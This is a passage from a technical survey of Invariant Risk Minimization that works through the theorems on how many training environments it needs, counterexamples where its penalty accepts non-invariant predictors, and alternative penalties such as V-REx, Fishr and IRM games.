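- invariant features z_c, Gaussian with mean y·μ_c and variance σ_c² in every environment,
- spurious features z_s, Gaussian with mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e², both of which change with the environment e.

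The paper calls the second group environmental features. The input x is a function of z_c and z_s that loses no information about them. Data are unlimited. The target is the *optimal invariant predictor*, which recovers z_c and weights it by 2μ_c/σ_c².

Let d_s be the number of spurious dimensions and m the number of training environments. For linear mixtures, Theorem 5.1 shows that if m > d_s, then under mild conditions no linear representation that satisfies the IRM constraints with a non-zero final predictor depends on z_s. If m ≤ d_s and the means μ_e are linearly independent, some representation that depends on z_s satisfies the constraints and has a lower risk than the optimal invariant predictor. The optimum of IRM is therefore the desired predictor exactly when m > d_s.

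Theorem 5.1 requires fewer environments than Theorem 9. With three invariant and six spurious dimensions, and a representation that keeps the three invariant ones, Theorem 9 requires at least ten environments and Theorem 5.1 requires seven. The gap is much larger for images, because Theorem 9's threshold depends on the number of pixels, which far exceeds the number of underlying features.

The second part of Theorem 5.1 rests on a simple construction. For two classes with Gaussian means ±a and variance b, the optimal coefficient is 2a/b. It is therefore enough to find a direction p, of length one, in which the mean is the same multiple of the variance in every environment:

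p·μ_e = c·σ_e² for all e.

The coefficient along p is then 2c in every environment. This condition gives m linear equations in the d_s entries of p, which have a solution if the means are linearly independent and m ≤ d_s.

In an example with two spurious dimensions, two training environments have unit variance and means (2, 0) and (0, 2). The direction p = (1, 1)/√2 gives p·μ_e = √2 and an optimal coefficient of 2√2, or about 2.83, in both environments, so the combination passes as invariant. It passes even under the original definition, which allows any final predictor, because the probability of the label given p·z_s is the same function in both environments. In a new environment with mean (−2, 0), however, p·μ_e is −√2 and the optimal coefficient is about −2.83, so the learned coefficient has the wrong sign.

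Suppose also that the classes are equally common and the invariant features have a signal strength ‖μ_c‖/σ_c of 1. The accuracies are then as follows.

| Features used | Both training environments | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant only | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Spurious direction p only | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| Both | 95.8% | 28.2% |

IRM and ordinary logistic regression on all the features both select the last row, which has the lowest training risk. By symmetry, the pooled ERM solution gives the two spurious features equal weights, and the best common weight is already optimal in each environment. The IRMv1 penalty is therefore zero at the ERM solution, and no penalty weight would move the model away from it.

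The middle row illustrates Theorem 5.3. With at most d_s environments and linearly independent means, there is a predictor that satisfies the constraints, uses only spurious features and makes fewer errors than the optimal invariant predictor in every environment where

σ_e·c > ‖μ_c‖/σ_c,

provided that the classes are not too unbalanced. In the example this reads 1.41 > 1. The result matters because Theorem 5.1 alone would allow the spurious features to play a negligible part. With more environments, the shared direction does become less informative. If m means of length 2 are at right angles to each other, the mean along the shared direction is 2/√m, so with four environments it only equals the invariant signal. In the simulations of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the condition nevertheless held until the number of environments was of the order of the difference between the spurious and the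 invariant dimensions.

They also tested the threshold with three invariant and six spurious dimensions. The invariant features allowed an accuracy of 71.9%, and the spurious ones allowed almost perfect accuracy on data like the training data. With up to six environments, IRM essentially matched ERM and failed when the spurious correlations were reversed. With seven or more, it came close to the optimal invariant predictor. It occasionally found the invariant solution with six, perhaps because the bad solution is then a single point that the optimiser can miss. The penalty weight and learning rate needed careful tuning, without which training often fell back to the ERM solution.

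The need for linearly many environments comes more from the objective than from the problem. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, show that in a variant of the same model, ERM and IRM both fail unless the number of environments grows at least linearly with d_s. Their algorithm, which repeatedly matches feature distributions across environments, succeeds with a number that grows only logarithmically with d_s.

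### Which differences between environments count

A third environment repairs the example only if the projection of its mean on (1, 1)/√2 differs from the √2 shared by the first two. Adding an environment with mean (−2, 0) leaves no direction p for which p·μ_e is the same in every environment, so the spurious features drop out. Adding one with mean (3, −1) changes nothing, because its projection is again √2.

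*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* makes this precise for a related model in which the label shifts the spurious features by an amount that depends on the environment. The invariant features are identifiable if the differences between these shifts span all d_s spurious dimensions. Since m environments yield at most m − 1 independent differences, this condition requires at least d_s + 1 environments, the same number as in Theorem 5.1. If the shift is the same in every environment, the invariant features cannot be identified even with unlimited data.

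With other kinds of variation, two environments can be enough for any number of spurious features. Extend the three-variable example by giving Y ten effects instead of one, each equal to Y plus its own unit noise. Consider a rule with weight a₁ on the cause and weights u₁, …, u₁₀ on the effects, and let U be the sum of the uᵢ. The derivative that the IRMv1 penalty squares is then

s·(a₁² + 2a₁U + 2U² − a₁ − 2U) + Σuᵢ².

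If it is zero for two different values of s, then Σuᵢ² must be zero, so every spurious weight vanishes. Here the variance of the label changes relative to the noise in its effects, which disturbs all spurious directions at once. In Theorem 5.1, by contrast, each environment has its own unrelated mean vector and rules out only some directions. This difference helps explain why Arjovsky and colleagues recovered the causal weights well from three environments in simulations with ten causal and ten non-causal variables, since their environments also differed in a single noise scale.

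In practice, nobody knows which kind of variation a collection of datasets contains. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) argues that guarantees based on sufficient and diverse training environments are weak because that assumption is impractical. It also proves that a model does not need such environments if it is optimal under every transformation of the inputs that leaves the causal features unchanged. Recolouring digits is such a transformation when shape determines the label. But IRM was meant to identify the spurious features, and listing all these transformations requires knowing them in advance.

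Collecting more environments can also rule out useful features. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) points out that each additional environment can only shrink the set of features that are invariant across all of them. A feature that predicts the label the same way in nine hospitals but differently in a tenth is excluded, even if the next hospital resembles the first nine. The count in Theorem 5.1 does not reflect this loss, because the theorem assumes that its invariant features are stable in every environment that could occur.

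### Non-linear representations

When the representation can be any function, counting equations no longer gives the number of environments needed. In Theorem 6.1, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that is invariant on nearly all the training data but behaves like ERM on data far from it.

If all the spurious variances are one, a sample from a Gaussian in d_s dimensions lies about √d_s from its mean. A ball with the somewhat larger radius √(κ·d_s), where κ > 1, contains nearly all the samples. Such balls are placed around the class means of every training environment. The representation outputs only the invariant features inside the balls and all the features outside them, where the final predictor weights the features as ERM would.

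The share of training data outside the balls is at most

p = exp(−d_s·min(κ − 1, (κ − 1)²)/8).

With d_s = 100 spurious dimensions and κ = 2, the probability p that an example falls outside the balls is about four in a million, so the constructed predictor would probably match the optimal invariant predictor on every example in a training set of 100,000. The penalty is of the order of p², multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of dimensions and the squared length of the means, so it is exponentially small in d_s. The ERM rule has a lower risk on the few examples outside the balls, so the constructed predictor may even achieve a lower value of the penalised objective than the invariant one.

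In a new environment whose means lie well outside all the balls, the predictor gives the same answer as the ERM rule on almost every example. If the new mean is a sufficiently large negative combination of the training means, and the ERM rule was reasonably accurate in each training environment, the predictor's error rate in the new environment exceeds 97.5% minus a small term.

This shows only that the objective permits such a predictor, not that gradient descent would find it. A network would have to learn a rather contrived switch between two modes. Other objectives face the same difficulty, since no training data can determine what a sufficiently flexible model does where there are no data. Rosenfeld and colleagues go further and argue that IRM offers no real improvement over ERM in the non-linear case, because ERM would also do well if the training environments covered the whole space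 of possible environments.

### Overlap between environments

That conclusion leaves out cases in which the same inputs occur in every environment and only their frequencies change. In the coloured-digit experiment, every combination of digit and colour occurs in all the environments, including the test environment, yet ERM fails when the correlation between colour and label reverses. Kamath and colleagues therefore argue that Theorem 6.1 relies on environments that barely overlap, which allows the representation to memorise them.

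If two environments have no inputs in common, the invariance condition does not constrain a flexible model, which can output the best logit for each input in the environment it came from. A multiplier of 1 is then optimal in both environments, so the penalty is zero even though the model uses every spurious feature. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* gives the example of bird photographs in one environment and bird sketches in the other. If even the ideal representation places them in different regions, IRM offers no advantage over ERM. With strong overlap, IRM may help, especially when models trained separately on the two environments disagree a lot. The paper explains this informally, in a dialogue in its supplement, and does not prove it.

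The objection narrows Theorem 6.1, but the concern remains because overlap becomes rare as dimensions increase. If the entries of two mean vectors are independent standard Gaussian draws in 100 dimensions, the means are about 14 standard deviations apart. For a given label, fewer than one example in a trillion then falls closer to the other environment's mean than to its own. Environments in 100 dimensions overlap only if they differ in few dimensions or by small amounts.

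Overlap does not always favour IRM over ERM either. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) examine linear classification in which the invariant features contain everything that the input reveals about the label. They expect this to hold for most images labelled by people, because annotators look at the animal and not the pasture. In their simplest example, the label equals an invariant bit, and a spurious bit matches it with a probability that varies between environments. Any linear classifier that gives the invariant bit more weight than the spurious bit makes no errors in any of these environments. With the error rate as the loss, all such classifiers are therefore invariant, and even infinitely many environments would not distinguish between them.

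The weight on the spurious feature does harm once that feature takes values that never occurred in training. With weights of 1 and 0.5 and a threshold halfway between the two classes, a spurious value of 5 outweighs an invariant bit of 0 and produces the wrong label. Ahuja and colleagues prove the general pattern for bounded features when a gap separates the two classes:

- If new environments may contain invariant features outside the training range, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the best possible error rate, because several boundaries fit the training data equally well.
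- If the invariant and spurious features jointly stay within the training range, both ERM and IRM succeed.
- If only the invariant features stay within it, both fail.

The invariance constraint makes no difference in any of these cases. It helps when the spurious feature adds information about the label that the invariant features lack, as in the coloured digits, where a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong and the colour correlates with the labels, errors included.

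### Identification from two environments

Kamath and colleagues also ask when invariance in the training environments implies invariance in a whole family of environments, where a parameter θ determines each environment's distribution. If the distribution only has to change continuously with θ, even uncountably many training environments may not suffice. They construct a family with θ between 0 and 1 in which the training environments are all those with θ below ¼, and a predictor that is invariant across all of these is not invariant across the rest.

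If the probabilities are analytic functions of θ, meaning that convergent power series describe them locally, and there are finitely many inputs and labels, then almost any two environments have exactly the same invariant predictors as the whole family. The values of an analytic function on a small interval determine it everywhere. For a fixed representation, the difference between the expected labels in two environments is an analytic function of the two parameters, so it is zero either for all pairs or only on a set of pairs of measure zero. Each representation groups the inputs, and finitely many inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways. For almost every pair of environments, the expected labels therefore differ under every grouping that is not invariant.

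This is consistent with Theorem 5.1, even though Gaussian probabilities are also analytic in their means, because the two results differ in the number of candidate representations. The direction (1, 1)/√2 passes for the pair of means (2, 0) and (0, 2) and fails for almost every other pair. But there are infinitely many directions, and every pair of linearly independent means has one that passes. Kamath and colleagues therefore require a set of training environments with positive measure when the input space is infinite. They also require one when the final predictor is a scalar, as in IRMv1, even if the input space is finite. The guarantee from two environments applies to an ideal version of IRM on small discrete problems and does not cover neural networks trained with the gradient penalty.

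### Limited data

All these counts assume that the distribution in each environment is known exactly. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* replaces the exact constraint with a tolerance ε on the penalty and analyses how many examples are then needed. If the expected label given all the inputs is the same in every environment, ERM and IRM approach the same solution and need a similar number of examples. If some inputs are effects of the label or share a hidden cause with it, ERM stays biased even with unlimited data. For linear models in sufficiently diverse environments, IRM comes within a distance √ε of the desired weights with a number of examples proportional to 1/ε², so halving the distance takes sixteen times as many examples. For polynomial models of degree p with n inputs, the number of environments needed grows as nᵖ, so a cubic model with ten inputs would need on the order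 of a thousand.

The paper's coloured-digit experiments use two training environments and vary the number of images. In the original version, colour depends on the label. In a second version, the digit alone determines the label, and biased selection of images links colour and label. The table gives error rates in the test environment.

| Training images | Original, ERM | Original, IRM | Selection bias, ERM | Selection bias, IRM |
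|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78.0% | 77.1% | 47.3% | 42.8% |
| 10,000 | 74.7% | 60.4% | 15.8% | 14.8% |
| 30,000 | 69.9% | 49.6% | 9.9% | 11.2% |
| 60,000 | 72.0% | 32.8% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

In the original version, IRM has almost no advantage with 1,000 images, even though the two environments are the same as with 60,000. More data helps ERM only in the second version, where ERM's solution is also the right one.

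Kamath and colleagues show that the exact constraints are sensitive to small sampling errors. Their model has two binary inputs. One has an error rate of 25% in all three training environments, and the other has error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. With these exact values, IRM with a scalar final predictor finds the stable rule. After changes of at most half a percentage point in each rate, about the sampling error of a 25% rate in 7,500 examples, only the constant zero predictor satisfies all three constraints. Each new environment adds another equation that noisy data will not satisfy exactly. The penalty weight should therefore grow with the number of examples, but slowly enough that the model does not have to fit the noise.

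*How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) proves that, for learning from several environments in general, the number of examples in each environment cannot be arbitrarily small, even when the number of environments tends to infinity.

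## Where the penalty accepts predictors that are not invariant

More environments and more data help only if the predictors with zero penalty are the invariant ones. Arjovsky and colleagues warned in their original paper that this may not hold. The invariance condition compares the final predictor w with every possible alternative, whereas IRMv1 checks only whether multiplying the output by a constant would lower the risk. The all-zero representation always passes this check. They expected the risk term to rule it out, but left open whether the two terms of the objective together would rule out every non-invariant predictor. Kamath and colleagues found one that is not ruled out, in a model with only two binary inputs.

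Every predictor that is invariant in the full sense has zero penalty, so a non-zero penalty proves that a predictor is not invariant. But some predictors that are not invariant also have zero penalty.

### One bit for the digit and one for the colour

The model simplifies the coloured-digit experiment. The label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The bit X₁ stands for the digit and disagrees with the label with probability α, the digit error, which is the same in every environment. The bit X₂ stands for the colour and disagrees with the label with probability β, the colour error, which changes between environments. Given the label, the two bits are independent. The loss is half the squared error.

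There are only four possible inputs, so Kamath and colleagues can check every way of grouping them to see whether the expected label in a group depends on β. The only invariant predictors are the constant zero and (1 − 2α)·X₁, the best prediction from the digit alone.

In the original experiment, the digit error is 0.25 and the training environments have colour errors of 0.1 and 0.2. ERM predicts 0.89 when both bits are 1 and −0.31 when the digit bit is 1 and the colour bit is −1, so the sign of its prediction follows the colour. If the colour error rises to 0.9, ERM is wrong 90% of the time and its loss is 0.985, about twice the loss of 0.5 from always predicting zero. Full IRM gives 0.5·X₁, where X₁ is the digit bit, and this rule has a loss of 0.375 in every environment. Scalar IRM, which requires only that the derivative with respect to the multiplier be zero, gives the same rule.

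### Four solutions instead of two

The two versions part ways when the digit error is 0.1 and the colour errors in training are 0.2 and 0.25. Consider rules of the form w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, which include the ERM solution and both IRM solutions. Let a = 1 − 2α and b = 1 − 2β be the correlations of the digit and the colour with the label. The correlation between the two bits is then ab, and the derivative that IRMv1 squares is

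w₁² + w₂² + 2ab·w₁w₂ − a·w₁ − b·w₂.

Only b differs between environments, and the terms that contain it add up to b·w₂·(2a·w₁ − 1). If the derivative is zero for two different values of b, this part must vanish, so either w₂ = 0 or w₁ = 1/(2a). In the first case, the remaining terms give w₁ = 0 or w₁ = a, which are the two invariant predictors. In the second case they give

w₂ = ±√(½ − 1/(4a²)),

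which adds two solutions that use the colour. Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM, supplied this derivation after Kamath and colleagues had found the solutions numerically. With a = 0.8, the four solutions and the ERM rule compare as follows.

| Rule | Weight on digit | Weight on colour | Loss at colour error 0.2 | Loss at 0.25 | Loss at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
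| Full IRM | 0.8 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Scalar IRM | 0.625 | 0.331 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Fourth solution | 0.625 | −0.331 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| ERM | 0.692 | 0.246 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

(Kamath and colleagues print 0.28 for the last entry, but the ERM predictor they list has a loss of 0.30.)

Full IRM allows only the rules in the first two rows. Scalar IRM allows those in the first four, of which the third has the lowest training loss. The third rule gives the colour more weight than ERM does, and at a colour error of 0.9 its loss is higher than ERM's and about twice that of the invariant rule.

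It passes the check because two effects cancel at w₁ = 1/(2a) for every colour error. When the colour agrees with the label more often, the predictions match the labels better, which favours a larger multiplier. But the colour then also agrees with the digit more often, so the predictions are larger on average, which favours a smaller multiplier.

The individual predictions are still wrong. When both bits are 1, the rule predicts 0.956, while the expected label is 0.946 in the first training environment, 0.929 in the second and zero at a colour error of 0.9. When the digit bit is 1 and the colour bit is −1, it predicts 0.294, while the expected labels are 0.385, 0.5 and 0.976. In each training environment, the overprediction in the first case offsets the underprediction in the second case. Wald and colleagues point out that requiring calibration at every predicted value rules out this rule.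 The rule's risk also changes with the colour error, unlike the invariant rule's. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that also penalising differences in risk removes the extra solutions.

The damage in this model affects confidence but not accuracy. ERM, full IRM and scalar IRM all follow the digit when the two bits disagree, so all three are right 90% of the time at any colour error. Scalar IRM does this whenever the extra solutions exist, because 1/(2a) is then larger than the weight on the colour.

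### More environments and larger penalty weights

For any fixed predictor, the derivative is a linear function of the colour error β, so if it is zero at two colour errors, it is zero at all of them. Two training environments therefore determine the solutions of scalar IRM for the whole family, and adding more environments from the family, even infinitely many, would not remove any of these solutions. For example, the rule in the third row also has zero penalty at a colour error of 0.9, where its loss is 0.38.

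Additional environments can change only which of the four solutions has the lowest training loss. With a digit error of 0.1, scalar IRM selects the invariant rule if the average colour error in training is between about 0.29 and 0.71. Adding the reversed environment to the two original ones would raise the average to 0.45, which is within this range, but it would require training data from the situation that the method is meant to prepare for. If the added environments all have colour errors below 0.28, scalar IRM still does not select the invariant rule, however many are added.

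Raising the penalty weight λ increases the reliance on the colour. For the ERM rule, the derivative is about 0.0013 in one training environment and −0.0013 in the other. The difference comes from the term b·w₂·(2a·w₁ − 1), which vanishes if the colour weight w₂ falls from 0.246 to zero or the digit weight w₁ falls from 0.692 to 0.625. The second change is smaller and raises the training loss less. With less weight on the digit, the weight on the colour rises to 0.331. Kamath and colleagues find that as λ grows, the IRMv1 solution moves smoothly from the ERM rule to the scalar IRM rule and relies more on the colour. Because the penalty of the ERM rule is so small, the scalar IRM rule has the lower objective only when λ exceeds about 1,900.

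Chen and colleagues examine training environments with colour errors of 0.11 and 0.4. The scalar IRM rule has losses of 0.12 and 0.22 in these environments, while the invariant rule has a loss of 0.18 in both. Both rules have zero penalty, but the scalar IRM rule has a lower total loss, so the invariant rule does not minimise the IRMv1 objective for any λ.

### How far neural networks reproduce the failure

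Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison on images of coloured digits, using the squared loss and the fully connected network of the original experiment. They trained 100 networks per method with random hyperparameters. With the original error rates, IRMv1 had a much lower test loss than ERM, although the network with the lowest training objective still did worse than always predicting zero. With the error rates of the failure case, the two methods had about the same test loss, and the networks chosen by training objective did about as well as always predicting zero.

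This only partly matches the two-bit model, which predicts that IRMv1 should do worse than ERM. The mismatch may arise because a network has to learn to read the digits, may misread some and may not reach the minimum of the objective. The choice of penalty weights may also have obscured the difference, since they ranged from 100 to one million on a logarithmic scale and about a third were therefore below 1,900. The failure was easier to see in a network that processed digit and colour separately, and it was clearest when colour was the stable feature and digit the spurious one. It was generally harder to see with the logistic loss.

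Wald and colleagues came closer using the logistic loss, with colour as the stable feature and the digit as the spurious one. Colour had an error rate of 0.05 in every environment, while the digit's error rate was 0.1 and 0.2 in training and 0.9 in the test environment. Among 100 IRMv1 networks, the one with the lowest training objective had a test loss close to the value that theory predicts for the extra solution. When the digit was the stable feature, the network misread digits at a rate nearly as high as the feature's 5% error rate, which made it hard to find the exact invariant classifier even with a penalty on miscalibration.

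Using the error rates from the original failure case, Chen and colleagues found that IRMv1 reached 76.8% accuracy in the test environment over ten runs, and ERM reached 73.3%. The best possible accuracy is 90%, and IRMv1 fell well short of the invariant rule.

The penalty is also an unreliable guide to which trained model is most invariant. Wald and colleagues trained 300 networks on coloured digits, 100 each with ERM, IRMv1 and a calibration penalty. They measured each network's IRMv1 penalty and calibration error on fresh data from the training environments. The correlation with test accuracy was −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty and −0.92 for the calibration error.

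### Several truly invariant predictors

Full IRM requires the expected label given the representation to be the same in every environment, but this does not stop the risk from changing with how often each value of the representation occurs. For example, a symptom may indicate a disease equally strongly in every hospital but be too rare in some of them to be of much use there.

Kamath and colleagues build a case with two inputs that take the values −1, 0 and 1. The expected label is 0.3·X₁ given the first input alone and 0.3·X₂ given the second alone, in every environment. X₁ takes each value a third of the time. X₂ is zero with probability ⅓ + 2θ, where θ lies between −⅙ and ⅓ and depends on the environment. The expected label given both inputs also depends on θ, in a way that averages out when only one input is known, so no invariant predictor can use both. The losses are

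0.47 for 0.3·X₁ and 0.47 + 0.09·θ for 0.3·X₂.

If θ is negative in all the training environments, X₂ is seldom zero in them and full IRM predicts from X₂. As θ approaches ⅓, X₂ becomes almost always zero and the loss approaches 0.5, the same as always predicting zero. The loss would have stayed at 0.47 if the predictor had used X₁.

The gap is small in this example, but a better penalty would not close it. Almost any two environments are enough to identify the invariant predictors correctly, and the error comes from choosing between those predictors by average training loss. Requiring the whole distribution of the label given the representation to be stable would not help, because both inputs already meet that condition. Requiring the joint distribution of label and representation to be the same in every environment would select X₁, but no predictor can meet this requirement if the class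 proportions change. In the three-variable example, it would also reject the cause of Y, because the variance of that cause differs between environments. The right condition depends on what is known about future environments.

### When no invariant predictor fits the sample

Small sampling errors can leave the constant zero as the only exact solution. The earlier example had three training environments, each with a digit error of 25%. If the digit errors are instead 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, a rule that uses only the digit would need weights of 0.510, 0.490 and 0.498 respectively. Adjusting the weight on the colour as well can satisfy two of the three equations, but not all of them.

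Such errors have little effect on IRMv1 while λ is moderate. Kamath and colleagues find that, as λ grows, its solutions for the exact and the altered data stay similar until the solution for the altered data jumps to zero. We can estimate the λ at which this happens by comparing objectives. Near the stable rule, the total penalty cannot fall below about 0.000035 and the summed risk is 1.16, against 1.5 for the constant zero. The constant therefore has the lower objective once λ exceeds about 10,000, which is within the range researchers have used for coloured digits.

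Here the constant is the true minimum of the objective, and training avoids it only by stopping at a local minimum, whereas in the other kind of collapse training gets stuck near zero although a better solution exists. Larger samples raise the threshold for λ. The errors in the estimated rates shrink with the square root of the number of examples, and the penalty is quadratic in those errors, so four times as many examples allow a λ about four times as large.

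Arjovsky and colleagues suspected a milder effect of this kind in their experiment. Their IRMv1 network was not perfectly invariant, particularly at extreme logits, where there were few examples for comparing the environments. Kamath and colleagues suggest requiring only that the final predictor come within some ε of the lowest possible risk in each environment, while still allowing w to be any function. They leave open how to do this in practice.

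### Where the scalar condition is sufficient

The extra solutions exist only if a² > ½, that is, if the digit error is below 0.146 or above 0.854. Between these values, which include the original coloured digits, scalar and full IRM agree for rules of the form w₁X₁ + w₂X₂. For the logistic loss, Kamath and colleagues report the same failure at digit errors below 0.077. The failure thus occurs when the stable feature is a very good predictor, which is also when the spurious feature can improve predictions least.

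Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee for linear regression also remains valid, given enough environments in general position. It does not cover the two-bit model, because flipping a label's sign is not the same as adding independent noise to it.

Even when the extra solutions exist, scalar IRM can be far better than ERM. Suppose the digit error is 0.1 and the colour errors in training are 0.02 and 0.05. Colour is then the better predictor, and ERM relies on it. At a colour error of 0.9, ERM is right 10% of the time, with a loss of 1.10. Scalar IRM returns the same flawed rule as before, but is right 90% of the time, with a loss of 0.38. It does worse than ERM when the digit is the stronger signal in training and ERM relies mostly on it.

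There is also some evidence that the penalty improves calibration in practice. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) varied λ on the coloured digits and found that larger values gave better calibration in the test environment.

As a more general remedy, Arjovsky and colleagues had suggested comparing w with a larger class of final predictors. This should exclude more non-invariant predictors, possibly with fewer environments, but they left open how to construct such a penalty. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) avoids the gap by testing directly whether the label is independent of the environment given a set of variables. Like invariant causal prediction, it selects from given variables, so it does not replace a penalty that can train a network on raw images.

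## Other penalties built on the same principle

IRMv1 requires one derivative of the risk to be zero in every environment. Later methods require some other quantity to be equal across environments, or keep the original condition and change the training procedure. Two earlier examples show how much the choice matters. In the two-bit model with a digit error of 0.1, IRMv1 selects a rule that uses the colour. In the three-variable example, it finds the stable rule Ŷ = X₁, which does not use X₂, the effect of Y.

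### Equal risks

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed V-REx, which penalises differences between the risks themselves:

minimise Σ R_e(f) + β·Var(R_1(f), …, R_m(f)) over f.

The idea comes from robust optimisation. Minimising the worst training risk protects only against mixtures of the training environments, which is why it failed in the three-variable example. Krueger and colleagues also allow negative weights on the easier environments. With two environments and a lowest permitted weight of −1, the objective becomes 2·R_max − R_min, which exceeds the harder environment's risk by the gap between the two risks. As the lowest permitted weight tends to minus infinity, only predictors with equal risk in every training environment remain. Krueger and colleagues found the variance penalty simpler and more stable than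 this minimax form.

Requiring equal risks across environments excludes the extra solutions of IRMv1 in the two-bit model. For a rule w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, the part of the loss that depends on the colour's correlation b with the label is b·w₂·(a·w₁ − 1), where a = 0.8 is the digit's correlation with the label. The risks are therefore equal only if w₂ = 0 or w₁ = 1.25, and the best rule that meets this condition is the invariant one.

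Unlike IRM, V-REx also responds to covariate shift, meaning changes in how often inputs occur. Krueger and colleagues added such shifts to the coloured digits by varying the balance of classes, digits or shades of colour. They tried 340 random hyperparameter settings at each level of imbalance. At some strong imbalances IRM never beat chance, while V-REx beat it in only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials for the three kinds of shift, respectively.

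The weakness of V-REx is that it penalises a correct predictor for having a higher risk where the label is noisier. In the three-variable example, the squared error s·[(1 − a₁ − a₂)² + (1 − a₂)²] + a₂² is the same for s = 10 and s = 20 only if the bracketed term is zero, which requires a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 1. An exact equal-risk constraint therefore selects Ŷ = X₂, which gives the effect X₂ even more weight than ERM does.

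Krueger and colleagues derive the same failure and show it in the linear simulations of Arjovsky and colleagues. V-REx recovered the weights about as well as IRM when the noise in the effects varied between environments, but when the noise in the label varied, its squared error on the non-causal weights reached 19.2 in one setting, compared with 0.10 for IRM. Subtracting the variance of Y from each risk did not help. In the three-variable example, always predicting zero satisfies the constraint after this correction, and no rule that satisfies the constraint has a lower risk.

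Their guarantee therefore assumes that the label noise does not change. In a linear causal model with all causes of Y observed, only the causal weights give equal risks across the environments, provided these include three different interventions on each input. The proof reduces equality of risks to a quadratic equation, which a wrong model can satisfy for at most two interventions. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) considered the theory behind V-REx inadequate and proposed a slightly different variance penalty, with a rule for choosing the penalty's weight.

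### Equal gradient variances

IRMv1 averages over all the examples in an environment, so overconfidence on some can offset underconfidence on others. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021), in *Fishr*, keep more of the information about individual examples. They compute the gradient of each example's loss with respect to the network's weights, take the variance v_e of these gradients in each environment, weight by weight, and penalise

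(1/m)·Σ ‖v_e − v̄‖²,

where v̄ is the mean of the v_e over the m environments. To save memory, they usually compute the gradients only for the last layer.

The justification is that gradient variances approximate the curvature of the risk. If two environments have the same risk and curvature around the final weights, a small change to the weights cannot help in one and do great harm in the other. The argument assumes that the final weights are a local minimum in every environment, a condition that no rule in the three-variable example meets. It also replaces the curvature matrix with its diagonal and estimates it in a way that Ramé and colleagues admit is not fully justified. The approximation was very good for a network after ordinary training on the coloured digits, where the cosine similarity between gradient variances and curvatures was above 0.99.

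Fishr has the same noise problem as V-REx. Ramé and colleagues prove that the component of their penalty for the last layer's bias compares the mean squared errors of the environments, and they call the whole penalty a version of V-REx that adapts to the features. In the three-variable example, with half the squared error as the loss, the gradients of the stable rule have variances of 100 and 310 in the first environment and 400 and 1,220 in the second. For Ŷ = X₂, the variances are 10 and 22 in the first environment and 20 and 42 in the second. The penalty is therefore about 230,000 for the stable rule and 125 for Ŷ = X₂.

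This problem does not arise when label noise is equal in all environments, as in the coloured digits. On those digits, Fishr reached 71.2% accuracy in the test environment with gradients from all layers and 69.5% with gradients from the last layer only, compared with 67.2% for V-REx and 65.6% for IRMv1. All three methods used hyperparameters tuned for IRMv1.

### One predictor per environment

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) keeps the original invariance condition but solves for it differently. Each environment e has its own final predictor w_e, but predictions in every environment use the average w_av = (1/m)·Σ w_e. Each w_e is trained to minimise the risk in its own environment, with the others held fixed. A solution is a Nash equilibrium, where changing any single w_e cannot lower the risk in its environment.

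If the class of final predictors is closed under addition and multiplication by constants, the equilibria yield exactly the invariant predictors. Each environment can then make the average equal to any function in the class by changing only its own predictor. At equilibrium, no environment can lower its loss this way, so the average is optimal for every environment. Since the final predictor w need not be a scalar or even linear, the equilibria exclude the extra solutions of IRMv1.

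Training updates each environment's predictor in turn to lower the risk in that environment. A second theorem allows the representation to be fixed as the raw input, which removes one of the two levels of optimisation. However, the theorem covers only representations that lose no information, and in the three-variable example the right representation has to discard X₂. If linear predictors can use both inputs, each update for the environment with s = 10 moves the average predictor to that environment's regression, and each update for s = 20 moves it back to the other. Each round shifts both weights of each environment's predictor by about 0.087 in the same direction as before, so the weights grow without limit and no equilibrium exists.

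### Features that are stable by accident

All these conditions can keep a spurious feature if it happens to be stable in the training environments, or if the invariant features already determine the label. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues add a preference for representations that carry little information, an idea known as the information bottleneck. Their practical objective is

Σ [R_e(Φ) + λ·(∂R_e(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1)² + γ·Var(Φ)].

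The penalty uses the variance of the output as a proxy for its entropy, because the Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given variance. In the paper's example, where the label equals an invariant bit, a representation that also keeps the spurious bit has more entropy but predicts no better.

The bottleneck cannot replace the invariance penalty. Suppose the label depends on two fair invariant bits together, with some noise, and a single spurious bit predicts it better in training. The spurious bit has less entropy than the two invariant bits, so the bottleneck penalises it less, and only the invariance condition excludes it. Combining the bottleneck with the invariance penalty gives guarantees in both kinds of problem. When the invariant features determine the label, up to noise, the guarantee requires a gap between the classes and invariant features that stay within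 their training range. The spurious features may go outside their training range, but in training they must be a linear function of the invariant features plus independent noise.

The training results did not always match the theory. On a synthetic task in which the invariant features determine the label, ERM had an error rate of 42% with three environments and IRMv1 had 45%. Adding the bottleneck reduced both to zero. With six environments, ERM with the bottleneck had an error rate of 2%, but IRMv1 with the bottleneck had 43%.

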